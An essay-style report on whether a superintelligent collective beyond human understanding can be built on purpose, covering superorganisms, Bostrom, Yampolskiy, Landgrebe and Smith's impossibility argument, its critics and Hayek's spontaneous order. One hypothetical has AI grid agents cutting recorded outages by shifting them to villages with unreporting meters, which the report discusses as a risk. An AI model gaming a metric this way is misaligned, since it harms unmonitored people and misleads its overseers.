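# Whether a superintelligent collective that humans cannot understand can be built on purpose

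## What a superintelligent collective is and what it means not to understand one

A superintelligent collective is a system of many minds, human or artificial, whose joint performance far exceeds that of any person or existing organisation. By the stricter definitions, nobody has built one yet. Researchers in AI, philosophy and the study of complex systems disagree about whether anyone could build one on purpose. A recurring difficulty is that people might be unable to follow how such a system thinks.

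Suppose a grid operator sets a thousand AI agents to work on a country's power network. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and exchanging messages. After a week, the agents deliver a plan with forty thousand changes. The operator tries it in one region, and outages and costs both fall, but none of the operator's engineers can explain why. Every message between the agents is saved, and most make sense individually, but there are more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and the summaries leave out whatever makes the plan work.

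Whether the operator created this planner deliberately, and whether the engineers fail to understand it, depends on what "create" and "understand" mean. The operator wanted a planner and paid for one, but never specified how it would plan. The engineers know roughly how agents work and can follow any message you pick out for them. People who disagree about the larger question are often using these words in different senses.

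### Superorganisms

Biologists had the idea of a group that acts as a single organism long before computer scientists took it up. In a passage quoted in *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms*, the entomologist William Morton Wheeler (1865–1937) compared the ant colony to an animal's body, with the queen as the egg from which the body grows and the castes as its tissues. Under the strict modern definition in *Superorganismal anisogamy*, a superorganism is a society whose breeding and non-breeding castes have irreversibly different bodies and cannot do without each other.

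*Revising the Superorganism* (Canciani, Arnellos and Moreno, 2019) describes how some species of the ant genus *Pheidole* keep the ratio of soldiers to ordinary workers near a level that suits the colony. Soldiers give off a chemical that stops larvae from becoming soldiers, so the more soldiers there are, the fewer larvae become soldiers. This feedback loop restores the ratio within a few generations of workers, without any ant keeping count. Most biologists think that loops like this one explain the whole colony, with no control from above, but Canciani and colleagues argue from honey bees that a higher level of organisation regulates the loops. So even people who know the chemical signals well can disagree about what sort of organisation the signals produce.

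Other authors have applied the word "superorganism" to humanity. Heylighen (2007), in *The Global Superorganism*, treated global society as a living system in which the market serves as a control mechanism, and he has called the network of people and computers its "global brain". Humanity fits the strict definition badly, since people change jobs and have children whatever their job is. A 1995 article listed in the bibliography *References on the Global Brain / Superorganism* concluded that humanity could not yet count as a superorganism and faced serious obstacles to becoming one. Writers on societies and on AI therefore usually need a looser definition, in which a superorganism is a group whose members depend on each other so much that the group acts as one.

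In neither sense does the word imply great intelligence. An ant colony is a superorganism, and it won't redesign a power grid.

### Collective superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "collective superintelligence" in chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014). The EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* entry defines it as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance "across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". Bostrom distinguished it from speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind does but much faster, and quality superintelligence, which does intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, much as humans do things that other animals cannot.

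*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, describes collective superintelligence as good at problems that can be split into parts and worked on in parallel. Adding members or organising them better improves it. Each member may think no better than a person does, in which case a person could follow any one of them. A quality superintelligence might have no part simple enough for a person to follow. But Bostrom also thought that each kind could eventually produce the others, so a collective that starts with members people can follow might not keep such members.

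Bostrom measured the threshold for superintelligence against the early twenty-first century, so a large company does not qualify, although AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* notes that it comes nearest to the collective kind of the three he describes. Against a Pleistocene baseline, present-day humanity would already come close to the threshold. Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a rough numerical threshold, requiring a system to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, so that they cannot win by first building a superintelligence and handing it the problem.

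Collective *intelligence* is a much weaker property, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. *Superminds Test* (2026) defines it with an inequality:

$$g(f_1, \ldots, f_n, \mathcal{I}) > \max_{i} f_i(x)$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is what agent $i$ produces alone on task $x$, $g$ is what the group produces, and $\mathcal{I}$ is the pattern of interaction among its members. The group is collectively intelligent if its output scores higher than its best member's on the same scale. A decent pub-quiz team meets this definition, but a thousand agents that never read each other's output do not, however good each of them is.

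The definition also requires the group to do this without a hierarchy or protocol set in advance. That condition makes sense for studying what agents do when left to themselves. A report on deliberate creation should not use it, because it would exclude by definition any collective whose hierarchy was designed. The inequality is worth keeping without it.

### People, machines, or both

The oldest candidates consist only of people, such as a science, a state or a very large firm. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* surveys experiments on small groups, including a 2010 study by Woolley and colleagues. The study found that groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and that this depended more on how well the members coordinated than on how clever the average or cleverest member was. Organising people better might therefore make a collective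 much more capable, but adding people looks less promising. A commenter under *Superintelligence 5* reported that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists grew by about the same factor, and blamed poor organisation. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. The discussion doesn't include the underlying counts, which would fit either explanation.

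The second candidate is a collective of people and machines. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call these mixed actors "centaurs". They have in mind arrangements that shift, so that one person might direct many agents in the morning and share a single AI with many other people in the afternoon. They expect eight billion humans to eventually interact with hundreds of billions of agents, and they think any leap in intelligence will come from that society rather than from one giant mind.

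A collective can also consist only of AI agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes a "patchwork" in which a network of specialised agents can do something that no single agent in it can, such as financial analysis. Genewein and colleagues imagine fully automated corporations. These would have advantages that human ones lack, because an agent can be copied together with its memories and an artificial chief executive could more or less literally talk to every employee. They also admit that specialisation among today's agents is often superficial. The agents are usually one general model with different instructions, and the gain comes from working in parallel. They write that it is an open research question whether many copies of one model can achieve more together than their number would suggest.

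A collective's membership affects who could understand it. If all the members are people, each piece of the reasoning came from a person who can be asked about it, which isn't guaranteed if the members are AI agents.

### Four ways of not understanding

A person may lack *the general principle*. In the dispute about bee colonies, for example, both sides can observe the bees, but neither has convinced the other about how the colony regulates itself.

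A person may know the principle a system works on and still not understand *a particular decision* it makes. The programmer who wrote a chess engine knows how it searches for moves but may have no idea why it just sacrificed its queen. Sometimes the explanation is short, for example that the sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves, and a patient player can check each one. For other decisions, the full explanation might be too long for anyone to follow.

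People can also understand *each part of a system but not the whole*. You could in principle rewrite any neural network as an enormous tree of "if" statements, read every line, and learn almost nothing about why the network does what it does. The grid operator's engineers are in this position with their file of messages. Several engineers who divided the file between them might do better than one, so it matters whether "nobody understands the plan" means that no single person understands it or that people can't understand it even by working together.

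Some things are *unclear now but not for ever*. Evans and colleagues give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy; the system, they write, "was functionally more intelligent than he was". That may be true, but a modern economist can explain what grain accounts do. The scribe's ignorance was due to his time and his place inside the system, and it doesn't show that the system was beyond human minds. Similarly, Genewein and colleagues suggest that markets of AI agents may surpass the comprehension of any individual participant, but an outside observer with good records might still understand them. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* predicts a global superorganism with an intelligence that "we at present simply cannot imagine", and "at present" leaves open the possibility that we later could.

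The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy claims that this lack of understanding is permanent, and two of his definitions recur throughout the debate. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) defines *unexplainability* as the impossibility of explaining certain decisions of an intelligent system in a way that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. Suppose a lender's neural network weighs a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that lists only the two most important facts is easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other ninety-eight contributed and might have changed the result. An explanation that lists all hundred with their weights is exact but useless to the applicant. *Incomprehensibility* means that no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions.

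Unexplainability and incomprehensibility, read strictly, are nearly the same claim. If no explanation is both accurate and comprehensible, then every accurate explanation is incomprehensible, and the converse also holds. The difference is that unexplainability concerns which explanations the system can give, even to another AI in Yampolskiy's usage, while incomprehensibility concerns what humans can understand. Yampolskiy argues that superintelligent systems are bound to make decisions that have no accurate and comprehensible explanation, though he grants that simple systems in narrow domains, such as a tic-tac-toe player, are fully explainable.

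Both definitions set a severe standard with the words "100% accurate" and "completely". Yampolskiy himself points out that people fall short of it with their own minds, since hardly anyone can explain how they recognise a face. Even if some of the agents' decisions fail this standard, as he argues, the engineers might still understand the plan well enough to notice that it cuts power to a hospital. Yampolskiy would object that almost understanding something is very different from understanding it, but whether the difference matters seems to depend on what one needs the understanding for.

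### Three grades of making

The most demanding way to make something is *blueprint design*, where the maker specifies the parts and how they produce the result. Engineers built early expert systems this way, by interviewing human experts and writing the rules down, and both the developers and the users could follow the outcome.

*Selection* requires less of the maker, who states a test, generates variants and keeps those that pass. Training a neural network is selection in a broad sense, although the usual procedure repeatedly adjusts one network to improve its score rather than breeding a population. The results can surprise the people who wrote the test. Evans and colleagues report that when developers rewarded models only for getting answers right, the models increasingly wrote their reasoning as a conversation between different voices that questioned and corrected each other, though nobody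 had asked them to. By prompting for more of this debate and amplifying it, the researchers found that the debate itself accounted for part of the gain in accuracy.

In the least demanding sense of building a collective on purpose, somebody *sets the conditions and waits*. For example, a firm opens a marketplace for agents, fixes the rules of payment and sees what develops. Genewein and colleagues take seriously both the possibility that people will design and orchestrate collectives of agents and the possibility that such collectives will emerge from markets for AI services. Economists use the term "spontaneous order" for an orderly pattern that arises from many people's actions without anyone planning it.

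Deliberate creation means making a system with the intention that it exist and have certain abilities, even if its maker hasn't specified how it works. Designing from a blueprint qualifies, and so does selection, because somebody chose the test. Setting conditions is a borderline case. A firm that opens its marketplace to get a superintelligence, and has some reason to expect one, creates it deliberately in a weak sense, but a firm that only wanted the transaction fees does not.

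A collective may not belong to a single grade, because its members and its organisation can come about in different ways. The grid operator's agents came out of training, which is selection, while an engineer may have decided who reports to whom. The grade can also change over time. For example, Evans and colleagues want developers to take the internal debates that training produced by accident and build them in deliberately, with roles and a hierarchy borrowed from research on human teams.

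### Three questions in one

This report's question contains three separate questions: whether a superintelligent collective that humans cannot understand can exist, whether people can make one intentionally, and whether they can make one that does what they intend.

A superintelligent collective might be possible even if nobody could make one intentionally, as might be true of a language or a city. Making one and controlling it are just as different. Suppose the agents lowered the number of recorded outages by moving them to villages where the meters don't report. The operator set out to make a planner that scores well on outages and succeeded, but didn't get the planner it intended. Not understanding the collective also causes different problems for someone who designs it than for someone who selects it. A designer needs to know the general principle, while a selector needs only a test that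 works. But a test misses whatever it doesn't measure, and those omissions are the greatest risk to a person who cannot follow the plan.

Arguments about prediction and control often borrow a theorem from computer science, the *halting problem*. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no single procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop. Imagine that somebody claims to have such a procedure and calls it `halts`. Then one can write this:

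```
program contrary:
    if halts(contrary) answers "yes", loop for ever
    if halts(contrary) answers "no", stop
```

`contrary` runs for ever if `halts` predicts that it will stop, and stops if `halts` predicts that it will run for ever, so any version of `halts` gets at least one program wrong. The theorem rules out a procedure that works for *all* programs, but many programs are easy to judge. One that prints "hello" and ends will obviously stop. Others are hard to judge even though they are tiny. For example, a program might go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Every line of it is easy to follow, but working out whether it ever stops would mean settling Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and which mathematicians failed to prove or refute for at least the next two and a half centuries.

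## The view that what cannot be modelled cannot be built

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that engineers can build only what they can predict with mathematics, and that nobody can predict a mind this way. People can write the Goldbach program without knowing whether it will ever stop, but Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone could make a mind without being able to predict what it will do. If they are right, a superintelligent version of the grid operator's planner will never exist, and nobody needs to worry about how to follow or control it.

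They argue that mathematics rules out artificial general intelligence (AGI), as it rules out a general solution to the halting problem, and not just that AGI is beyond today's technology. By AGI they mean AI that is at least as intelligent as a human being or copes about as well with the problems of the human world. A superintelligent collective of machines would be an AGI, since it would outperform people across very general domains. They think no machine will ever match even a crow's general abilities, though they are enthusiastic about AI for narrow tasks.

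### The argument step by step

Landgrebe and Smith give a simplified version in their foreword, which runs roughly as follows:

1. To build an AGI, engineers need technology at least about as intelligent as a human being.
2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
3. To emulate a system's behaviour in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts the behaviour.
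4. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.

It follows that nobody can build an AGI.

The third step rests on a distinction between describing, explaining and predicting. Plain English is enough to describe how a parrot looks for food, but predicting what it will do next requires a mathematical model of the causes. On this view a computer only runs mathematical models, so it has nothing to run without one.

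The fourth and fifth steps depend on what counts as a complex system. Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with *logic systems*, such as a clock, whose behaviour can be predicted almost exactly with mathematics. *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* (Simon, 2023) lists the seven features they use to distinguish them. A stock market has most of these features. Firms enter and leave, so the market's parts and boundaries keep changing. The parts differ in kind and can change their roles. The market depends on its surroundings, such as the law and the harvest, and a steady supply of new money and news keeps it from reaching equilibrium. It is also chaotic, meaning a tiny difference today can become a large one next month. The remaining feature, that all four basic physical forces act together in the system, fits a brain better than a market.

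The remaining feature, *non-ergodicity*, matters most for AI, because it limits what anyone can learn from averages. One die thrown six thousand times gives about the same average as six thousand dice thrown once, so you can predict either average from the other. But a bankrupt firm stays bankrupt, so the average fortune of many firms this year is a poor guide to what will happen to one firm over a century. Landgrebe and Smith add that the behaviour of complex systems depends on much more of their history than the last step or two.

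To support the claim that nobody can model such systems, they survey a long list of failures. They count turbulence, the swirling of a fluid, among the simplest complex systems. Two 1941 papers by the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov raised hopes of understanding it that physicists later gave up. The standard neuroscience textbook has 1,696 pages and almost no mathematics. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an essay by an anonymous reader, adds the example of the roundworm *C. elegans*. It has only 302 neurons, and researchers have mapped every connection between them, but they still can't model its behaviour.

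Mathematicians might invent something new, but Landgrebe and Smith argue that it would have to be a bigger advance than the invention of calculus, and they say that Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance would never come.

### Why they think more data would not help

Developers train chatbots on examples instead of writing equations for what they should say. Landgrebe and Smith argue that more examples cannot make up for the missing theory of a complex system, because training works only if the examples resemble later inputs, and in a complex system they stop doing so.

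Saba (2022), in a review that shares the book's title, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, explains this with the book's example of driverless cars. Suppose developers train cars on recordings of a busy junction. Once a third of the cars there drive themselves and always brake for people, pedestrians learn to step out without looking and human drivers learn to push in. The recordings then no longer match the traffic at the junction. New recordings would help only until the retrained cars changed the traffic again.

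Open conversation has the same difficulty. What a remark means depends on the remarks before it, and each reply changes the context for the next. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) quotes Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion that "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material". A distribution here is the source of the examples, with its own pattern of common and rare cases. Landgrebe and Smith expected machines that talk without an adequate model to answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question, and to keep failing to understand puns.

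The argument looks even stronger for a collective. Landgrebe and Smith describe languages and societies as complex systems made of complex systems. To predict the grid operator's planner, an engineer would need to model each agent and also how a thousand agents change what the others do. Each agent's surroundings consist largely of other agents, like those of a driverless car among driverless cars. If people belong to the collective too, the engineer would also need to model their brains.

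But one step of the argument is weaker for a collective that includes people, because it already has human brains and doesn't need software that emulates one. To rule out such a collective, Landgrebe and Smith need the broader principle that people can't engineer *any* complex system they can't predict. They hold something close to this, since they also deny that anyone could create a new kind of intelligence by engineering a complex system other than a machine. Friedrich Hayek had earlier made a related argument about planned economies.

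### Whether a builder needs to predict

Saba calls Landgrebe and Smith's book perhaps the strongest case ever made against human-level AI. He is more pessimistic than they are about conversation, because they allow that chatbots can work in narrow domains, while he thinks language is all or nothing. But he rejects their inference that something can't be built because nobody can model it.

Saba's example is a program in LISP, a language in which a program can rewrite its own instructions while it runs. Such a program can refer to itself, like `contrary` in the proof about halting, so no general method predicts what all such programs will do. A programmer can still write one, and an ordinary computer will run it. Saba overstates this a little when he says nobody can model the behaviour of such programs, because many self-modifying programs are easy to predict. But the Goldbach program supports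 his point, even though it doesn't modify itself.

So people can build some things they cannot predict, but this doesn't show that they can build a superintelligence. Unpredictable programs written at random will almost always be useless, and the grid operator wants a system that plans well. Saba's example leaves open how a builder could aim for an ability without predicting how the system will produce it, which developers claim to do when they train a model.

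Landgrebe and Smith also have an answer that doesn't depend on prediction. They argue that anything that runs on a computer, however surprising, follows the computer's rules and is therefore a logic system. In their view, people can build baffling programs, but a program can't have the properties that make brains intelligent. The same would apply to a collective made up only of AI agents, because one large computer could in principle run them all. People could build such a collective, but it would never be intelligent enough, which is a different claim from the one in this section's title.

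Simon doubts that programs lack the seven features. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules, patterns grow, interact and change their surroundings. Judged inside the simulation, they arguably meet all the criteria. He also points to neural networks during training, when the parameters keep changing and a small difference can lead to a different result. He adds that even if nothing on a computer qualifies, people can assemble and program clusters of living nerve cells. The two authors have replied that a program may produce output like a complex system's without being one. That may be so, but the operator needs a planner with good output, and their reply doesn't show that only a complex system could supply it.

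Engineers also build many ordinary things whose behaviour they cannot fully predict. Rapaport points out that the book's own examples of systems that defy exact analysis include steam engines and computers, both of which people build. In reply to other critics, Landgrebe and Smith have granted that a machine needs a testing scheme and that the scheme need not be mathematical. They gave the example of tyres, since they know of no mathematical model of how friction slows a car. I think this concession is more damaging to their third step than anything else anyone has said about it, because a test is what someone who builds by selection needs.

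Proponents of this view have agreed that people can create intelligence without mathematics, by having children. Parents create a mind on purpose without a model of it, but they don't engineer it. So the argument applies only to engineering in a strict sense, close to designing from a blueprint, and there are other ways to create something deliberately.

### Whether nobody can, or nobody can yet

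Rapaport, a computer scientist and a colleague of Smith's at Buffalo, concentrates on the claim that complex systems cannot be modelled mathematically. He says this could mean either that nobody currently knows a method for doing so or that no such method could exist. The conclusion that machines will *never* match people requires the second reading, but he finds support only for the first. The book's wording often fits the first reading, with phrases such as "any known type of mathematical model" and "any existing form of mathematics".

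Proving the second reading would require assuming that such a method exists and deriving a contradiction, as Turing did in his proof about halting. Landgrebe and Smith don't do this for complex systems, but instead cite failed attempts and the opinions of eminent physicists. Rapaport points out that people before Newton and Leibniz could not have imagined the calculus either. He is also unpersuaded by their comparison with perpetual motion, because perpetual motion violates known laws of physics, while no known law forbids an AGI.

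The definition of a complex system is also a problem. At one point Landgrebe and Smith describe complex systems as those that nobody can model well enough for reliable use in technology. That definition makes the fourth step true automatically, but then nobody can know that the brain is a complex system without first showing that nobody could model it that well. If the seven features define a complex system instead, it is much easier to agree that the brain is one, though Simon notes that researchers dispute how chaotic a healthy brain is. But then somebody has to prove that systems with those features can't be modelled that well, and Rapaport can't find that proof.

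He also argues against Landgrebe and Smith by quoting the textbook they rely on most, by Stefan Thurner and colleagues, which rejects the idea that complex systems are incomprehensible by nature and calls them "algorithmic". Landgrebe and Smith have answered that the word refers there to processes in nature, not to programs. They may well be right about the word, but their answer does not refute the textbook's rejection of incomprehensibility.

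### How close a copy has to be

The second step, that engineers must emulate the human neurocognitive system, is open to the objection that simulating it may be enough. Two programs can sort the same list of names, one by swapping neighbours until the list is in order and the other by splitting the list and merging the sorted halves. On Rapaport's definitions, the programs *simulate* each other because they give the same results, but do not *emulate* each other because they take different steps. Rapaport, who quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly," thinks most AI researchers want only simulation.

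The definition of a superintelligent collective sets a level of performance and doesn't mention how people think, so a planner that worked nothing like a brain would qualify if its plans were good enough.

Rapaport also thinks that Landgrebe and Smith demand too much accuracy. They write that for an AGI doing complex tasks in natural surroundings "inexact predictions are insufficient", and that driverless cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof. People drive without such proof. He suggests that a sensible standard is whether the cars cause fewer serious accidents than people do, even if some are of new kinds. He also argues that every usable model leaves things out, because a mind that attended to everything would be too overwhelmed to act.

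The two authors have replied that their argument doesn't depend on models being perfect. They say nobody can model, at any level of exactness, even a parrot that masters a new situation at the first attempt. This is a better position than the one Rapaport attacks, but it makes the word "impossible" harder to justify. If a model only has to be accurate enough for the job, then whether one can be built depends on the job, and a general theorem about complex systems doesn't establish how much accuracy a planner for a power network needs.

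Simon makes a similar point with hurricanes. Forecasters can't say to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Copying a particular person's mind would be like making the exact forecast. An AGI would only have to be another system of the same general type, and what defines the type is human-level intelligence, not human complexity. He also asks in what sense people cope with complex systems. They cope with a hurricane only in the sense that they use a rough forecast and leave town, and a machine could do that too.

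### What became of the predictions about conversation

Landgrebe and Smith published the book in August 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chatbots in 2026 can hold long conversations on subjects that nobody chose in advance and explain most puns, and they usually respond to a cry for help by urging the user to call the emergency services. They still make mistakes, some serious, but the book's broad prediction about open dialogue has failed. Driverless taxis also carry passengers in several cities, but they remain a small part of the traffic, so nobody has yet tested the harder case of streets full of cars that adapt to each other.

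The second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025) keeps the core argument and, according to The Portobello Bookshop's description, extends it to large language models. Landgrebe and Smith maintain that ChatGPT changed nothing. They say a language model computes a likely continuation of the text without understanding it. They also point out that within a few exchanges a conversation can take more courses than there are stars in the galaxy, so nobody could collect examples of them all.

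The count is right, but the same argument would wrongly imply that networks can't learn to classify photographs they have never seen, since there are also vastly more possible photographs than anyone could collect. Rapaport agrees that ChatGPT has no understanding, but allows that it arguably gives replies that suit a conversation as a whole, which Landgrebe and Smith thought nobody could gather the data for. If the remaining objection is that the machine doesn't understand, it has little bearing on whether a collective could outperform people.

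The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten suggests that the argument supports a different conclusion. Complexity may prevent people from ever formally guaranteeing that an intelligent system is safe, but it may not prevent them from building one, because people build things they don't understand all the time.

### The argument that learning would take too long

Landgrebe and Smith say that nobody could collect the right data. Iris van Rooij and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), conclude that nobody could make a human-like system even with the right data. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can get as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. They claim that finding a program that behaves like a person is still *intractable*, meaning roughly that the time required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could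 finish.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out their theorem before attacking it. Each example pairs a situation with a behaviour, and the examples come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Dr Ingenia must find a program $A$, no longer than a given limit, such that

$$P_A - \frac{h}{b} \ge \epsilon(n)$$

In this inequality, $P_A$ is the probability that $A$ behaves in a human-like way in a situation drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, $b$ is the number of possible behaviours, $h$ is the number of those that would be human-like in that situation, and $n$ is the size of the problem. The fraction is the score blind guessing would get. If 10 out of 200 possible replies are human-like, guessing succeeds 5% of the time, and $A$ must do better than that by a margin $\epsilon(n)$. The margin may shrink as the problem grows, though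 no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$. Dr Ingenia's method doesn't have to work every time, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible. Van Rooij and colleagues call their result the Ingenia Theorem. It sounds so strong because the standard is very low, and meeting even that is intractable.

The proof links the task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of examples, each a string of bits with a one-bit answer. Either some short, fast program is guaranteed to predict every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than chance, and the problem is to say which. If Dr Ingenia had a fast method of learning, she could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If that program did noticeably better than chance, a perfect program must exist, and otherwise none does. But computer scientists regard Perfect-vs-Chance as intractable because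 of a result that Shuichi Hirahara published in 2022, so no such fast method can exist.

Guerzhoy objects that $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of human behaviour in the informal account, but in the proof it can be any distribution from which a computer can sample efficiently, and the learner has to succeed on all of them. A method might learn human behaviour very well but fail on the strange examples that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard. Dr Ingenia then couldn't use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so there would be no contradiction.

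To show that the proof is flawed, he replaces "human-like behaviour" with "the correct label for a picture in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that learning to label these pictures is intractable, yet networks learned to do it years ago. It would also imply that no machine could learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

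In his view, the proof establishes only that no method can efficiently learn everything a fast program can compute, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. But human behaviour is far from arbitrary. A record of chess games, for instance, contains almost no illegal moves. Learning methods also have built-in biases towards some patterns, which can suit the material. Convolutional networks, the kind that first did well on ImageNet, learn natural images easily because their structure fits how those images are organised.

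Van Rooij and colleagues could try to repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that is unlearnable. People can follow algorithms, and some algorithms, such as good encryption, produce output that nobody can work backwards from. Guerzhoy doubts that this would help much. People mostly need pen and paper for such work, and learning may become easier if the data include what they write down. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key, learning is impossible for the uninteresting reason that the data are incomplete.

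Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that a machine can't learn to behave like a person, not that he has shown it can. Even a repaired theorem would concern machines that learn to imitate people, while the grid operator judges its planner by outages and costs. Guerzhoy thinks a repair would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour. If Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody can give one, the second impossibility argument becomes harder to complete, though a proof might need only a few well-chosen properties instead of a full description.

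## The view that such a mind can arise but not be designed

Some writers agree with Landgrebe and Smith that no engineer could design a superintelligent collective in advance, but think that one could still arise or is already forming. They reason from the world economy, which coordinates the work of billions of people even though nobody modelled it before it existed.

### Knowledge that no planner has

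The economist Friedrich Hayek supplied the main argument for this view, although he was writing about central planning. Many economists treated planning as calculating the best use of resources from what everyone wants and what is available. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek objected that nobody ever has all this information in one place. Millions of people hold it in fragments that often contradict each other.

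Much of this knowledge concerns a particular place and moment. A shipper can earn a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. Such knowledge isn't in textbooks and may be worthless by next week, but Hayek thought it as useful to society as knowledge of better techniques.

Hayek argued that even if everyone sent in reports, a central planner would have to work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in important ways. A ministry's table might show forty spare transformers without showing that six of them are behind a flooded road. Conditions also change every day, and goods keep flowing only because one firm steps in when another fails to deliver. He concluded that the people on the spot have to make the decisions.

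Those people still need to know something about the rest of the economy, and they can learn enough from prices. Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin. Either way the price rises and users of tin economise, without knowing which happened. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices also rise, and the adjustment spreads to people who have never thought about tin. Hayek allowed that a single mind with all the information could conceivably have reached the same solution, but no such mind exists.

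Hayek's argument is about getting information to the planner, so it is weaker for a collective of AI agents. The grid operator has every message in one file and can copy any agent's memory, and another AI might be able to read it all. Much of the knowledge that Hayek thought was stuck in separate heads would then be available. Part of the argument still applies, because the agents discovered things during the week that nobody knew when the operator wrote their instructions, so the operator couldn't have listed the forty thousand changes in advance. But the same is true of a team of engineers sent to inspect substations, and a firm can create such a team on purpose.

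### Neither natural nor artificial

In *The Results of Human Action but not of Human Design* (1967), Hayek argued that people overlook unplanned orders partly because they inherited the ancient Greeks' division of everything into the natural and the artificial. A language fits neither category, since people made it by talking but nobody planned it. Hayek took his title from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson, who wrote that nations "stumble upon establishments" that nobody designed (reproduced by the Online Library of Liberty).

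In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), Hayek explained the rules behind such orders as the result of a kind of selection among groups. Some groups happened to adopt rules that helped them survive, and the rules lasted because the groups did, even when members disliked the rules or saw no reason for them.

This account explains how existing orders arose, but it doesn't show that nobody could produce one deliberately. Bakers used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew what it was, and factories now grow it to order. In 1945 Hayek wrote that nobody had yet designed an alternative to the price system that kept some of its advantages, such as people's freedom to choose their work and use their own knowledge. The fact that nobody had done it doesn't show that nobody could, which is the same gap Rapaport found in Landgrebe and Smith's argument.

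### The global brain

Heylighen's model of a global superorganism extends this kind of order to the whole planet. People with tools make more tools and raise more people, so society keeps producing its own parts, much as a living body does. The market keeps goods in supply through prices without anyone in charge, much as a *Pheidole* ant colony maintains its ratio of soldiers to workers.

The network of people and computers is supposed to do for knowledge what the market does for goods. Heylighen, in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, wrote that "no individual, organization or machine is in control of this system". A general reason for this in his model is the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's principle that a controller needs at least as much variety as the thing it controls. Hospital managers, for example, can't supervise every movement of a mop, so they hire a cleaning firm, tell it which rooms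 to clean and to what standard, and leave the method to the firm. As more of society works this way, fewer people are in a position to direct the details.

The hospital's managers do get clean rooms, though, and they can change firms if the rooms are dirty. They keep a good deal of control over the result even though they have given up control of the method. Heylighen gives government a similar role. Markets produce speculative bubbles and pollution, and he thinks an outside body has to correct these with taxes and regulations that apply to everyone. Voters can replace a government that does this badly, an option nobody has with the global market.

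Heylighen explains how a global brain could form using the computer scientist Valentin Turchin's idea of a *metasystem transition*, in which independent units become parts of a larger whole with a new level of control. Single cells once became animals this way. These transitions are rare because free riders profit from others' efforts and contribute nothing. Heylighen and the social scientist Donald Campbell proposed that people tend to conform to the majority around them, which puts a lone free rider under strong pressure, and that the groups with the most cooperative rules then outcompete the rest. Heylighen adds John Stewart's argument that a warlord who starts out exploiting a community may find that he has to protect it and help it prosper, or a rival will displace him.

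If these mechanisms work, they explain why people cooperate on a larger and larger scale, but a cooperative society isn't necessarily a very intelligent one. Some enthusiasts have tried to get from cooperation to intelligence by arguing that a brain has ten billion neurons and the Earth would soon have almost ten billion people, so a new level of organisation was due. Heylighen dismisses this as a coarse analogy and notes that the usual estimate is now a hundred billion neurons.

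He preferred to describe how a network could learn. If many people read two web pages in quick succession, the link between the pages should grow stronger, as connections between brain cells do when the cells fire soon after one another. He and Johan Bollen built a small prototype on this principle. When they activated the concepts "building", "work" and "paper", the prototype brought up "office".

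The prototype fits poorly with the idea that a global brain is nobody's product, because two people designed how it learns. The same is true of the most capable systems that people now consult online. A few companies deliberately trained them, though on text that millions of people had written for other reasons.

### A map that changes the traffic

In *The Third Law*, the historian of science George Dyson (2019) imagines a system that gives drivers a live map of highway traffic in exchange for their speed and location. Drivers who see a jam take another road, which changes the map and so changes what the next drivers do. The map soon controls the traffic without anyone directing it, and Dyson writes that there is no "controlling model of the system except the system itself".

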